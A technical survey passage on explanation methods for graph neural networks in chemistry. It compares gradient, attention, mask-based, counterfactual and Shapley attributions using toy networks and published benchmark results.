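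However, these scores are for the final node vectors, which already mix information from several atoms. Pope and colleagues also averaged the scores over all layers. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) instead summed the scores from layers 1, 3 and 7 of a seven-layer network and did not set negative scores to zero, so that evidence against a class counts too. It then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and kept atoms above 0.7. Rescaling one molecule's scores this way always gives some atom a 1, even if no atom mattered much.

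Averaging the gradient over atoms also assumes that the readout treats all atoms alike. The readout of the three-atom AND network uses only atom *a*. With all three features at 1, the network's layer gives *a*, *b* and *c* the values 1, 2 and 1. Only the value at *a* reaches the output, so the average gradient is ⅓ and the scores are ⅓, ⅔ and ⅓. Atom *c* gets the same score as *a*, although it has no influence on the output. Grad-CAM is safer for properties of whole molecules, which Pope and colleagues used it to explain. On their three molecular datasets, its maps for the two classes differed more than those of the other methods, but this difference doesn't show that the maps are faithful.

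### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a reference input *x′* to the actual input *x*:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tau (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\tau$$

An atom's score is the sum over its features. If *f* is differentiable almost everywhere, the scores satisfy completeness:

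$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

For the three-atom networks with the reference *a* = *b* = 0, both features equal τ along the path. The AND network's output stays at 0 until τ = ½ and then rises with slope 1 in each feature, while the OR network's output rises with slope 1 in each feature until τ = ½ and then stays flat. The integral is ½ for both networks, so each atom gets ½ and the two scores add up to the output of 1.

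| Scores of (*a*, *b*) at *a* = *b* = 1 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, input times gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Integrated gradients from (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Integrated gradients from zero corrects the OR scores but makes the two rules look the same. The scores in the last row distinguish the rules because the reference already contains *a*, so they measure what *b* adds. A chemist can learn more from a well-chosen reference than from a neutral one, but has to know which comparison to make.

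The path is also a choice. If it raises *a* first and *b* second, *b* gets the whole output under AND and *a* gets it under OR, and the scores are still complete. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that, among methods based on a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles. Several other sets of axioms also lead to the straight line. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats this as support for the method but notes that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Other reasonable methods give different scores. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients from zero gives all the credit to *x*₁, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can be added, give half to each. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that preferring either answer is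 somewhat subjective.

In practice, an average of the gradients at points along the path replaces the integral. The paper recommends 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own gradient, and advises checking that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, to within about 5%. With 20 evenly spaced points, the OR network's scores are 0.45 each if the software sets the slope at the kink to zero. They add up to 0.9 instead of 1, so 20 points are too few.

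Completeness lets a user add up the scores to see how much each group of inputs contributed to a prediction. For one molecule that a network predicted to be active, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. But completeness does not make the individual scores meaningful. The path from an all-zero reference passes through inputs that represent no molecule, and the gradients at those inputs count fully toward the scores. Matuszek and colleagues built a network that reliably detects its motif, but integrated gradients spreads the scores across the molecule.

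The method can also score edges by giving each one a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open) and integrating as all the gates open together. Di Mauro and colleagues show that the scores then depend on where the gates act. For example, suppose a layer averages a node's value with those of its two neighbors, and all three values are 1. If the gates multiply the messages after the layer has fixed its weights at ⅓, the output rises from ⅓ to 1 and each edge gets ⅓. If the gates act before the layer computes its weights, the output stays at 1 and each edge gets 0. Both sets of scores are complete, because each adds up to the change in output along its own path. The position of the gates matters in GCNs and attention networks but not in GINs, whose sums have no weights to recompute.

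### Relevance for walks

A score for a node cannot show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) developed GNN-LRP to address this in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*. The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which treats the output as the total relevance and passes it down through the network. At each unit, LRP divides the relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to that unit's input.

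In a GNN the edges enter the computation again at every layer, so the output of a network with *T* layers contains products of *T* edge weights. Schnake and colleagues therefore assign relevance to walks. A walk names one node per layer, from the input to the last layer, and each step either follows an edge or stays at the same node. For a GCN the rule is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, w^{\wedge}_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j' \in J'} \lambda_{J'K}\, h_{j'}\, w^{\wedge}_{j'k}}\; R_{kL\ldots}, \qquad w^{\wedge} = w + \gamma \max(0, w).$$

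*J*, *K* and *L* are the walk's nodes in successive layers, and *j* and *k* are single units in the vectors of *J* and *K*. λ is the edge weight, *h* is the unit's value and *w* is the trained weight. The fraction is the share of unit *k*'s input that came from unit *j*. The rule sums over the units of node *K* but not over different nodes, so the relevance belongs to one walk. A larger γ favors positive contributions and makes the scores less noisy, while γ = 0 gives a version of input times gradient for walks.

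A small calculation shows what walks add. Let two plain sum layers, without nonlinear units, run on the chain *a*–*b*–*c* with all features at 1, and take the output from *a*. It equals 2*a* + 2*b* + *c* = 5. Five walks end at *a*, and each has relevance 1:

- *a* → *a* → *a*
- *b* → *a* → *a*
- *a* → *b* → *a*
- *b* → *b* → *a*
- *c* → *b* → *a*

Adding up the walk scores by starting atom gives node scores of 2, 2 and 1. If *b* is removed, the node scores suggest that *a* and *c* together still contribute 3. But only the first walk avoids *b*, so the walk scores predict an output of 1, which is what the network returns. The walk scores show that *c* contributes only jointly with *b*.

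Walk scores do not capture every joint effect. In the one-layer AND network, the walks *a* → *a* and *b* → *a* get ½ each, which suggests that *a* alone would produce ½, but the network returns 0 for *a* alone. The two atoms interact inside a nonlinear unit with a constant of −1, and Schnake and colleagues' exact decomposition covers only networks without such constants.

The constants also leave LRP open to an objection from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different scores. For example, the OR rule can be written as 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*) or as max(0, *a* + *b*) − max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), with the same outputs. At *a* = *b* = 1, the unit in the first version is off, so the output comes entirely from the constant and the atoms get no relevance. In the second version, each atom gets ½ when γ = 0. A possible reply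 is that a walk is meant to describe the route inside the network, which can differ between networks with the same outputs. This reply is weaker for the OR example, because both versions send the same two messages.

The other difficulty is computation time, because each walk requires its own forward and backward pass. Methanol has 16 walks in a one-layer network, 50 with two layers, 152 with three and 468 with four, and larger molecules have far more. Schnake and colleagues suggest grouping atoms first and splitting only the groups with high relevance, or abandoning a walk once its relevance falls below a threshold.

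Later work uses the form of the rule to avoid listing every walk. At the level of single units, a walk's relevance is a product with one factor per layer, like the probability of a sequence in a Markov chain. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* therefore totals the relevance of all walks inside a subgraph by adding up partial results layer by layer. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) finds the most relevant walks in a similar way. Its algorithm keeps only the best continuation from each unit at each layer, so the time to find the top walk grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

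Factors can be negative, and two negatives multiply to a positive, so the algorithm ranks walks by absolute relevance and then picks out the positive ones. Chemists want walks over atoms, and the relevance of each atom walk is the sum of the relevances of many walks over units. Many weak unit walks can therefore add up to one strong atom walk, which makes the search for atom walks approximate, though Xiong and colleagues found the error negligible in their experiments.

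In tests that added or removed nodes in order of relevance, GNN-LRP came first or joint first in 13 of 14 comparisons. Schnake and colleagues also applied it to SchNet, a network that predicts molecular energies from atom types and distances. Across 1,000 molecules, average bond relevance rose from single to double to triple bonds, although the network never received bond types as input. This order matches bond strength, which makes the explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful.

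Conversely, an explanation can be faithful to the network but wrong about the science. In *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested input times gradient, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, GNN-LRP and nine other methods on four datasets from particle physics and biochemistry for which the correct explanation is known. In one, the task is to detect a tau particle that decays into three muons, and the correct explanation is the set of detector hits that the muons left. Post-hoc explanations generally matched the patterns that influenced the network better than the patterns that determined the label. They also varied greatly between accurate networks that differed only in their random starting point. Averaging the explanations of several networks brought them much closer to the correct one. Such an average may help a physicist,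 but it does not faithfully explain any one of the networks.

### Attention weights

Reading a GAT's attention weights requires no backward pass. The weights show the exact proportions in which a layer mixed the vectors of a node and its neighbors, but not how the mixture affected the output. *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026), which maps attention over the drug candidate verubecestat, adds integrated gradients because a weight cannot show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. Even a large weight may multiply a vector that contains nothing later layers use. The weights at each node also sum to 1 even when all its neighbors are irrelevant.

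Different attention weights can produce the same prediction. The three hydrogens on methanol's carbon have identical features, so moving first-layer attention from one to another would leave the carbon's vector unchanged. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) summarizes a long dispute over attention, in which research on language models found that different weights can give the same prediction in trained networks too. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the test, for example on whether a model performs worse when its attention is uniform. A study with human participants found that attention did not increase their trust in a model, but this leaves open whether attention is faithful.

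Graphs add a problem of their own. Each edge has a separate weight in every layer, and *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) notes that combining them is far from trivial. The usual practice is to average over layers. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that this misrepresents the computation and multiply weights along paths instead. If $A^{(l)}_{wu}$ is the weight that node *w* gives to neighbor *u* in layer *l* of *L*, the score of that edge for the output at node *v* is

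$$\phi_{wu} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(l+1)}\big]_{vw}\, A^{(l)}_{wu}.$$

In their example, the edge from node 40 to node 27 has weight 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second, and the output comes from node 27. The second-layer weight affects the output directly, while the first-layer message is scaled by the weight that node 27 gives itself in the second layer, also 0.25. The edge's score is therefore 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475, whereas averaging the two layers' weights gives 0.575. Averaging also counts second-layer weights elsewhere in the graph, which can no longer affect node 27.

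Shin and colleagues tested both scores by setting the raw attention score of one edge at a time to zero, before the softmax, and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the correlation between that fall and each of the two scores for the edge (1 is perfect, 0 is none), for two-layer networks on three citation graphs. GATv2 is a revised GAT.

| Graph | GAT, averaged | GAT, along paths | GATv2, averaged | GATv2, along paths |
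|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| CiteSeer | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| PubMed | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Averaged attention, the form most studies have used, is a poor guide to what the network relied on. Shin and colleagues conclude from the path scores that attention networks are "highly explainable". The results support this for the GAT but hardly for GATv2, whose path scores are almost useless for predicting how far the probability falls when an edge is masked. GATv2's path scores were better at identifying the few edges that matter most. On Cora, they ranked edges whose masking changed the predicted class above the others 96% of the time. The path scores' success on the GAT may also be partly due to the test, because masking an edge's attention has little effect if the edge received little attention to begin with.

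*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attention-based explanations are also unstable when a graph gains edges or nodes. Some of this instability arises because the attention weights at a node sum to 1, so any new neighbor with a positive weight leaves less for the existing ones, even if its message makes no difference to the prediction.

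## Methods that search for a small subgraph or a small change

These methods alter the input and observe how the output changes, rather than tracing the output back through the network. They look for either a small part of the graph that is enough to keep the prediction or a small change that overturns it. Trying every option is rarely possible, since even a molecule with 25 bonds has 2²⁵ subsets of bonds, about 34 million. Many methods therefore replace the yes-or-no choice for each bond with a number between 0 and 1 (a soft mask) and adjust these numbers by gradient descent.

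### GNNExplainer

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$ of limited size that has the most mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the output is. The first term doesn't depend on the subgraph, so the task is to find a subgraph on which the network is as certain as possible. Taken literally, this has a flaw, because the network could be just as certain of a different class. The loss that Ying and colleagues use in practice avoids the problem by specifying the predicted class $c$. With the two penalties they add, it is

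$$\min_M\; -\log P\big(c \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_e \sigma(M_e) \;+\; \mu \sum_e H\big(\sigma(M_e)\big).$$

$A$ is the adjacency matrix, $X$ holds the node features, and $M$ has one adjustable number per edge, which σ converts to a mask value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each edge by its mask value. The size penalty, with weight λ, grows with every edge kept. The entropy penalty, with weight μ, is highest at ½ and so pushes mask values toward 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts $M$ while the network's own weights stay fixed, and the method then removes edges with low values. The optimization has to be repeated for each new graph. The user must choose the size of the explanation. On synthetic graphs, Ying and colleagues set it to the size of the planted motif, which a scientist would not know.

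A second mask covers the features, with one entry per feature, shared by all nodes. Setting a masked feature to zero would hide its importance if zero is informative for that feature, so GNNExplainer replaces it with a value drawn from the data. This can still produce a blank atom. If the mask hides only the feature that marks carbon in methanol, and the replacement value comes from a hydrogen, the carbon atom's features become (0, 0, 0), which represents no element.

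To see how the penalties work in the three-atom networks, let *a* = *b* = 1, treat the output as the probability of the predicted class, and let *m* be the mask on the edge *a*–*b*. The layer then passes on 1 + *m*. The AND network outputs *m*, so with λ = 2 and no entropy penalty the loss is −log *m* + 2*m*, which is lowest at *m* = ½. Adding the entropy penalty with μ = 1 moves the minimum to *m* = 1, so the edge stays. The OR network outputs 1 whatever *m* is, so the loss is lowest at *m* = 0 and the explanation contains no edges. This is correct in that *a* alone is enough, but it doesn't show that *b* alone would also be enough.

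### PGExplainer and GraphMask

Repeating the optimization for every molecule is slow. PGExplainer, which Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, introduced, instead trains one small network to score edges in all graphs. It reads the final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ of the two nodes that an edge joins:

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i \,\|\, z_j]\big), \qquad \hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

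To explain a single node, the MLP also takes that node's vector as input. During training, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and a small τ pushes the mask value $\hat e_{ij}$ close to 0 or 1. The GNN therefore mostly receives graphs whose edges are either present or absent, while the randomness still allows gradients to reach the MLP. The loss again rewards keeping the original prediction and penalizes large explanations. A trained PGExplainer needs only one pass for a new graph, which made it up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer.

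PGExplainer also ranked the edges of the expected motifs higher, by up to 24.7% in relative terms on graph classification. For molecules, however, Luo and colleagues treated the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the correct explanation and excluded the nonmutagenic molecules, which have no such motif. Like the self-explaining networks that Tai and colleagues tested, PGExplainer can score an edge highly because of the edge's surroundings.

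GraphMask, from Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, gives each message its own gate, so an edge can matter in one layer and not in the next. A closed gate does not silence the message but replaces it with a trained constant vector $b^{(k)}$:

$$\tilde m_{uv}^{(k)} = z_{uv}^{(k)}\, m_{uv}^{(k)} + \big(1 - z_{uv}^{(k)}\big)\, b^{(k)}$$

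Here $z$ is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one. Replacing a message keeps the number of incoming messages the same, which matters because a network may perform badly on nodes with unusually few neighbors. A small network, trained on many graphs, sets each gate from the message and the vectors of the nodes that send and receive it. It has no access to later layers or to the final prediction. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the change in output below a chosen tolerance.

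The reason for withholding the final prediction is clearest in a test with a known answer. Schlichtkrull and colleagues built star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 colored edges and trained a network to predict, given two colors, whether the first was more common than the second. The network was right every time, so it must have used all edges of both colors. In the table, precision is the share of edges marked by the explainer that had one of the two colors, and recall is the share of edges with those colors that the explainer marked.

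| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the smallest sufficient set of edges | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each graph separately | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, gates from one shared network | 98.8% | 100.0% |

When a network counts edges to decide whether a graph has more black or blue ones, a single black edge is enough to produce the answer "more black". For a graph with four black edges and three blue ones, GNNExplainer therefore keeps one black edge and discards the other six, although the network counted all seven. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The problem is the objective of finding the smallest sufficient subgraph, so a better search would not help. A chemist who used GNNExplainer on a network that counts hydroxyl groups could get back only one of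 the groups.

The same bias appeared in a network for answering questions about text. GNNExplainer gave the first of three layers only 4.3% of its total score, yet removing that layer's messages lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the last layer. Most of the messages that GraphMask kept were in the first layer. These applications were all in language processing, so they don't show how well GraphMask works on molecules.

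### Masks that change from run to run

GNNExplainer can also give different answers for the same graph, and the three-atom chain shows one way this happens. The edge *b*–*c* has no influence on the output, so with λ = 2 and μ = 1 its loss is 2*m* + *H*(*m*), which is lowest at *m* = 0. But above *m* ≈ 0.88, increasing *m* lowers the entropy penalty faster than it raises the size penalty, so gradient descent moves *m* toward 1. The edge therefore ends up in the explanation if *m* starts at 0.9, but not if it starts at 0.5.

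GNNExplainer's results can also vary between runs on trained networks. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph with different starting masks, and the resulting edge rankings were often only weakly correlated. The main experiment used 100 optimization steps. In a separate trial with up to 1,600 steps, they could not confirm that the rankings had settled at any number of steps. They describe this trial as exploratory, but it is reason enough not to interpret a single run.

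Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, tested how much explanations change when the graph changes slightly. They added or removed two edges while keeping the prediction correct, the originally marked edges in the graph and the distribution of neighbor counts nearly the same. On MUTAG, edits chosen to mislead GNNExplainer replaced 65% of the edges in its explanation on average, and random edits replaced 35%. For PGExplainer the figures were 65% and 45%, so sharing one explainer across graphs did not make it robust. The edits also worked on explainers they were not designed for, replacing 54% of the edges marked by a gradient method.

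These numbers probably overstate the fragility. Restarting GNNExplainer changes its explanation even without an edit, which could account for part of the 35%. A changed explanation can also be correct, because a network may predict the same class for a different reason once the graph has a new edge. Adding two arbitrary bonds to a molecule is also not a small change. But targeted edits damaged the explanations much more than random ones in nearly every test, and a chemist comparing explanations for two similar molecules cannot assume that a difference between the explanations comes from the network.

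### Replacing masks with noise

A soft mask value of ½ gives the network a bond at half strength, which no training molecule had. In *NICE*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe how this can weaken the network's signals. Multiplying every message in a layer by ½ cuts its squared length to a quarter, and the next layer starts from these weaker signals. In a linear network that only adds up neighbors' messages, the squared length falls to 1/64 by the third layer. The output may then change because the signals are too weak, even if the mask removed nothing important. This shift appeared even when the mask kept exactly the edges of the known correct explanation, so choosing better edges would not remove it.

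Their repair is to corrupt a message without shrinking it. NICE mixes the message $m_e$ on edge *e* with a random vector $\epsilon_e$ of the same length:

$$\tilde m_e = \sqrt{\rho_e}\; m_e + \sqrt{1-\rho_e}\; \epsilon_e$$

The message is intact at $\rho_e = 1$ and pure noise at $\rho_e = 0$. The random vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so the cross term averages to zero and the expected squared length stays the same. NICE then looks for the smallest sum of $\rho_e$ that keeps the predicted class probable, averaging over 16 draws of noise and penalizing variation between them. Finally, it moves from full corruption to this solution and sums each edge's contribution to restoring the prediction, much as integrated gradients does.

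The table shows how well three explainers ranked the edges of the expected pattern above other edges on eight molecular tasks (100 is perfect, 50 is chance). The network was always a GIN.

| Task | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | NICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 66.8 | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| Benzene ring | 61.7 | 76.4 | 86.6 |
| Alkane and carbonyl | 67.2 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 66.8 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
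| Indole | 60.9 | 63.8 | 82.9 |
| PAINS (groups that cause false positives in assays) | 58.1 | 64.4 | 76.5 |
| More than four rings | 63.0 | 63.5 | 83.2 |
| Ring of more than six atoms | 65.3 | 69.2 | 84.2 |

NICE also beat the six other methods in the comparison on all eight tasks by this measure. But GNNExplainer had a better balance of precision and recall on the alkane task, and D4Explainer found more of the correct edges on the benzene task. High agreement with the expected pattern doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. The GIN that Proszewska and colleagues trained was poor at recognizing large rings, so on the last task a network may not rely on the ring that counts as the correct answer.

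The paper's own comparison of masks and noise gives a further reason for caution, because noise at the settings used barely separated correct explanations from random ones. On the ring-counting task, keeping the correct edges intact and masking the rest degraded the prediction by 0.57 on a normalized scale. Using noise instead of masks reduced this to 0.02, but the figure was still only 0.04 when the intact edges were chosen at random. On the large-ring task, the figures under noise were 0.14 for the correct edges and 0.13 for random ones. The paper correctly takes these results as evidence that noise disturbs the network less than masking does. A corrupted message can also be unfamiliar to the network even if it keeps its length. In the three-atom chain, *b* sends 0 or 1, but fully corrupting a message of 1 gives +1 or −1 with equal probability.

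### Counterfactual explanations

GNNExplainer looks for a part of the graph that keeps the prediction. A counterfactual explainer looks for the smallest change that alters it. If removing an atom means setting its value to 0, the three-atom networks at *a* = *b* = 1 give opposite answers to the two searches:

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest part that keeps the output at 1 | *a* and *b* together | *a* alone, or *b* alone |
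| Smallest removal that changes the output to 0 | *a* alone, or *b* alone | *a* and *b* together |

Counterfactuals can therefore distinguish the AND network from the OR network, which integrated gradients from zero could not do. Removing one atom is enough to flip the AND network's prediction, while flipping the OR network's prediction requires removing two. The user also doesn't have to choose the size of the change in advance. However, several changes may be equally small, and an explainer that returns only "remove *a*" for the AND network omits the other atom, which matters just as much.

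CF-GNNExplainer, from Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, searches for edges to remove so that a node gets a different class. Let $B$ be a matrix with a 0 for each removed edge and a 1 elsewhere. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\hat c = c]\; \log P\big(c \mid B \odot A,\, X\big) \;+\; \beta \cdot (\text{number of edges removed}),$$

where $c$ is the original class and $\hat c$ the class after removal. The first term lowers the probability of the original class and switches off once the class has changed. To get a $B$ that gradient descent can adjust, the method keeps a table of continuous numbers, converts them with σ and rounds at ½. The network therefore only ever receives whole edges, which avoids half-strength bonds. After a fixed number of steps, the method returns the smallest change that altered the class.

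On three synthetic datasets, it found counterfactuals for most nodes and removed fewer than three edges on average, with at least 94% accuracy against the planted motifs. But it can only remove edges, so a node always keeps its own features. On the three-atom chain, removing *a*–*b* flips the AND network's prediction, but removing edges can't flip the OR network's prediction because *a* still contributes its own 1.

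### Counterfactuals that are real molecules

Chemists already use counterfactual reasoning when they compare similar molecules with different activity to help decide what to make next. For that decision, "it would cross the blood–brain barrier without the carboxylic acid" is more useful than a score for each of 30 atoms. Unlike a subgraph, a counterfactual can also identify something that is missing, as when adding a nitro group changes the prediction from harmless to toxic.

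Most arbitrary edits to bonds give invalid molecules, so chemical explainers generate their examples in other ways. MEG, a molecular explainer by Numeroso and Bacciu, trains a reinforcement learning agent to propose edits, with rules that keep the results reasonable. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, point out that this needs a separate round of training. Their own method, MMACE, needs none. For a molecule *x* and a model $\hat f$, it looks for

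$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat f(x') \neq \hat f(x).$$

*A Perspective on Explanations of Molecular Prediction Models* notes that in philosophy, the distance in a counterfactual is between possible worlds. Chemists can use molecular similarity instead. MMACE lists the small fragments in each molecule and calculates the distance as one minus the Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of fragments the two molecules share divided by the number found in at least one of them.

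To generate candidates, MMACE writes the molecule in SELFIES, a text notation in which every string represents a molecule with permissible bonds. It inserts, deletes or replaces up to two symbols at random and repeats this to produce 3,000 variants. It runs the model on all of them and keeps those whose prediction differs from the original molecule's. For solubility, Wellawatte and colleagues counted a change of one log unit, a factor of ten, as a different prediction. MMACE then groups the remaining variants by similarity and returns the one closest to the original molecule from each group. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for any kind of model, including GNNs.

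In one MMACE example, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees, not a GNN) predicted that a molecule would not cross the blood–brain barrier. The closest counterfactuals removed or altered its carboxylic acid group. This result is plausible because such acids are mostly charged in the body, and charged molecules cross membranes poorly. A molecule with permissible bonds may still be unstable or impossible to synthesize, so MMACE can also draw its candidates from PubChem, a database of known compounds. The closest known compound may be less similar to the original molecule, though.

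### Comparing counterfactual explainers

Newer explainers can add edges as well as remove them, but their developers mostly compared them with methods that only remove them. In September 2026, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias tested six explainers in *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, using seven datasets for classifying whole graphs and four for classifying single nodes. For whole graphs, they added a random baseline that tries combinations of up to two edge additions and two removals until the predicted class changes.

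The next table gives results for two of the datasets. In BA-2Motifs, each graph is a random graph with either a house-shaped motif or a five-node ring attached, and the attached motif determines the class. BBBP contains molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier. The molecules have 24 atoms and 25 bonds on average. "Flipped" is the share of graphs for which the explainer found edits that change the predicted class, "edits" is the average number of edges added or removed, and "on motif" is the share of edits that touched the attached motif.

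| Explainer | BA-2Motifs: flipped | Edits | On motif | BBBP: flipped | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 100% | 1.0 | 60% | 65% | 1.6 |
| GCFExplainer (seeks changes that work for many graphs) | 100% | 4.3 | 45% | 100% | 16.8 |
| CF² (only removes edges) | 79% | 5.1 | 59% | 22% | 2.1 |
| D4Explainer (diffusion model) | 88% | 36.7 | 44% | 90% | 10.5 |
| RSGG-CE (generative adversarial network) | 96% | 8.5 | 32% | 34% | 4.7 |
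| GIST (style transfer) | 57% | 29.6 | 27% | 38% | 28.0 |

No explainer did best on every measure, and some made changes too large to be useful to a chemist, because the result was a different molecule that didn't explain the prediction for the original. GIST made 28 edits to molecules with about 25 bonds, and GCFExplainer flipped the prediction for every molecule but made about 17 edits to do so. A flip also counted even if the edited graph was chemically impossible. CF² kept its changes small but failed on most molecules. Random search did surprisingly well, with the smallest changes on BBBP and more flips than three of the five explainers, though it took about 43 seconds per molecule and ran out of time on many. D4Explainer needed more than five hours of training on BBBP, while RSGG-CE needed about one second.

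The ability to add edges helped in some of the tests on single nodes. On Tree-Cycles, where the task is to recognize nodes in a ring attached to a tree, CF-GNNExplainer flipped the prediction for only 39% of nodes, while D4Explainer flipped it for all of them with 1.3 edits on average. Only 59% of CF-GNNExplainer's edits touched the ring, far below the accuracy of at least 94% that Lucic and colleagues reported on the same kind of graph. The two studies used separately trained networks and may have counted matches differently, but the gap suggests that the earlier figure doesn't hold for every trained network.

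### When a flip exposes the network

Random search flipped the network's prediction for every BA-2Motifs graph with a single edit, and 40% of those edits did not touch the house or ring motif that determines the class. An added edge can create a new ring elsewhere, which may explain some of these cases. An edit that leaves the motif intact is a faithful counterfactual because it changes the prediction, but it reveals a weakness of the network and does not show what makes a graph belong to the class.

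The search alone gives no way to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, which are inputs built to fool a model. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge that both come from minimal changes that alter a prediction, and that one difference is the intent. They relied on the planted motifs to check that their counterfactuals were informative. Similarly, Villia and colleagues could measure how many edits touched the motif only on synthetic graphs, where the motif is known.

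With real molecules, even the size of the change does little to show whether a changed prediction is an error. If a network changes its toxicity prediction when a distant methyl group moves by one position, it may be wrong, or it may have learned an activity cliff, a pair of nearly identical molecules with very different activity. The version of MMACE that draws on PubChem helps here because its counterfactuals are known compounds. Some may already have a measured value that a chemist can look up before treating the changed prediction as a fact about chemistry.

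## Methods that share credit among parts of the graph

The Shapley value gives each atom a number that takes every combination of removals into account, whereas a counterfactual search only finds removals that change a prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn a payoff together and have to divide it. For a GNN, the players are parts of the graph (atoms, bonds or larger fragments) and the payoff is the network's output.

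### The Shapley value

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts, and let $\nu(T)$ be the output when only the parts in $T$ are present. Game theorists call such a set $T$ a coalition. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T)\big].$$

The bracket is what part $i$ adds to a coalition. The weights have the same effect as adding the parts one at a time in random order and averaging what $i$ adds when its turn comes. Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

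- **Efficiency:** the scores are complete, with the output when every part is absent, $\nu(\emptyset)$, as the reference.
- **Symmetry:** two parts that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a part that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of two networks are the sums of their scores.

These properties make the division fair, but not necessarily informative. In the three-atom chain at *a* = *b* = 1, with absent atoms set to 0, the Shapley value averages what an atom adds before and after the other one joins. Each atom therefore gets ½ under both AND, where the two atoms cooperate, and OR, where they substitute for each other.

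### Scoring pairs and larger groups

The difference reappears once pairs get scores too. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, start from a quantity called the discrete derivative, which compares what two parts add together with what they add separately:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = \nu(T\cup\{i,j\}) - \nu(T\cup\{i\}) - \nu(T\cup\{j\}) + \nu(T)$$

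A positive value means synergy and a negative value means redundancy. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of this quantity over all coalitions of the other parts. For *a* and *b*, the index equals 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under OR.

Möbius interactions go further and give every group of parts its own term, which is the contribution that no smaller group can account for:

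$$m(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,\nu(T)$$

| At *a* = *b* = 1 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of *a* and *b* | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Interaction index of the pair | +1 | −1 |
| Möbius interactions of *a*, *b* and the pair | 0, 0, +1 | +1, +1, −1 |

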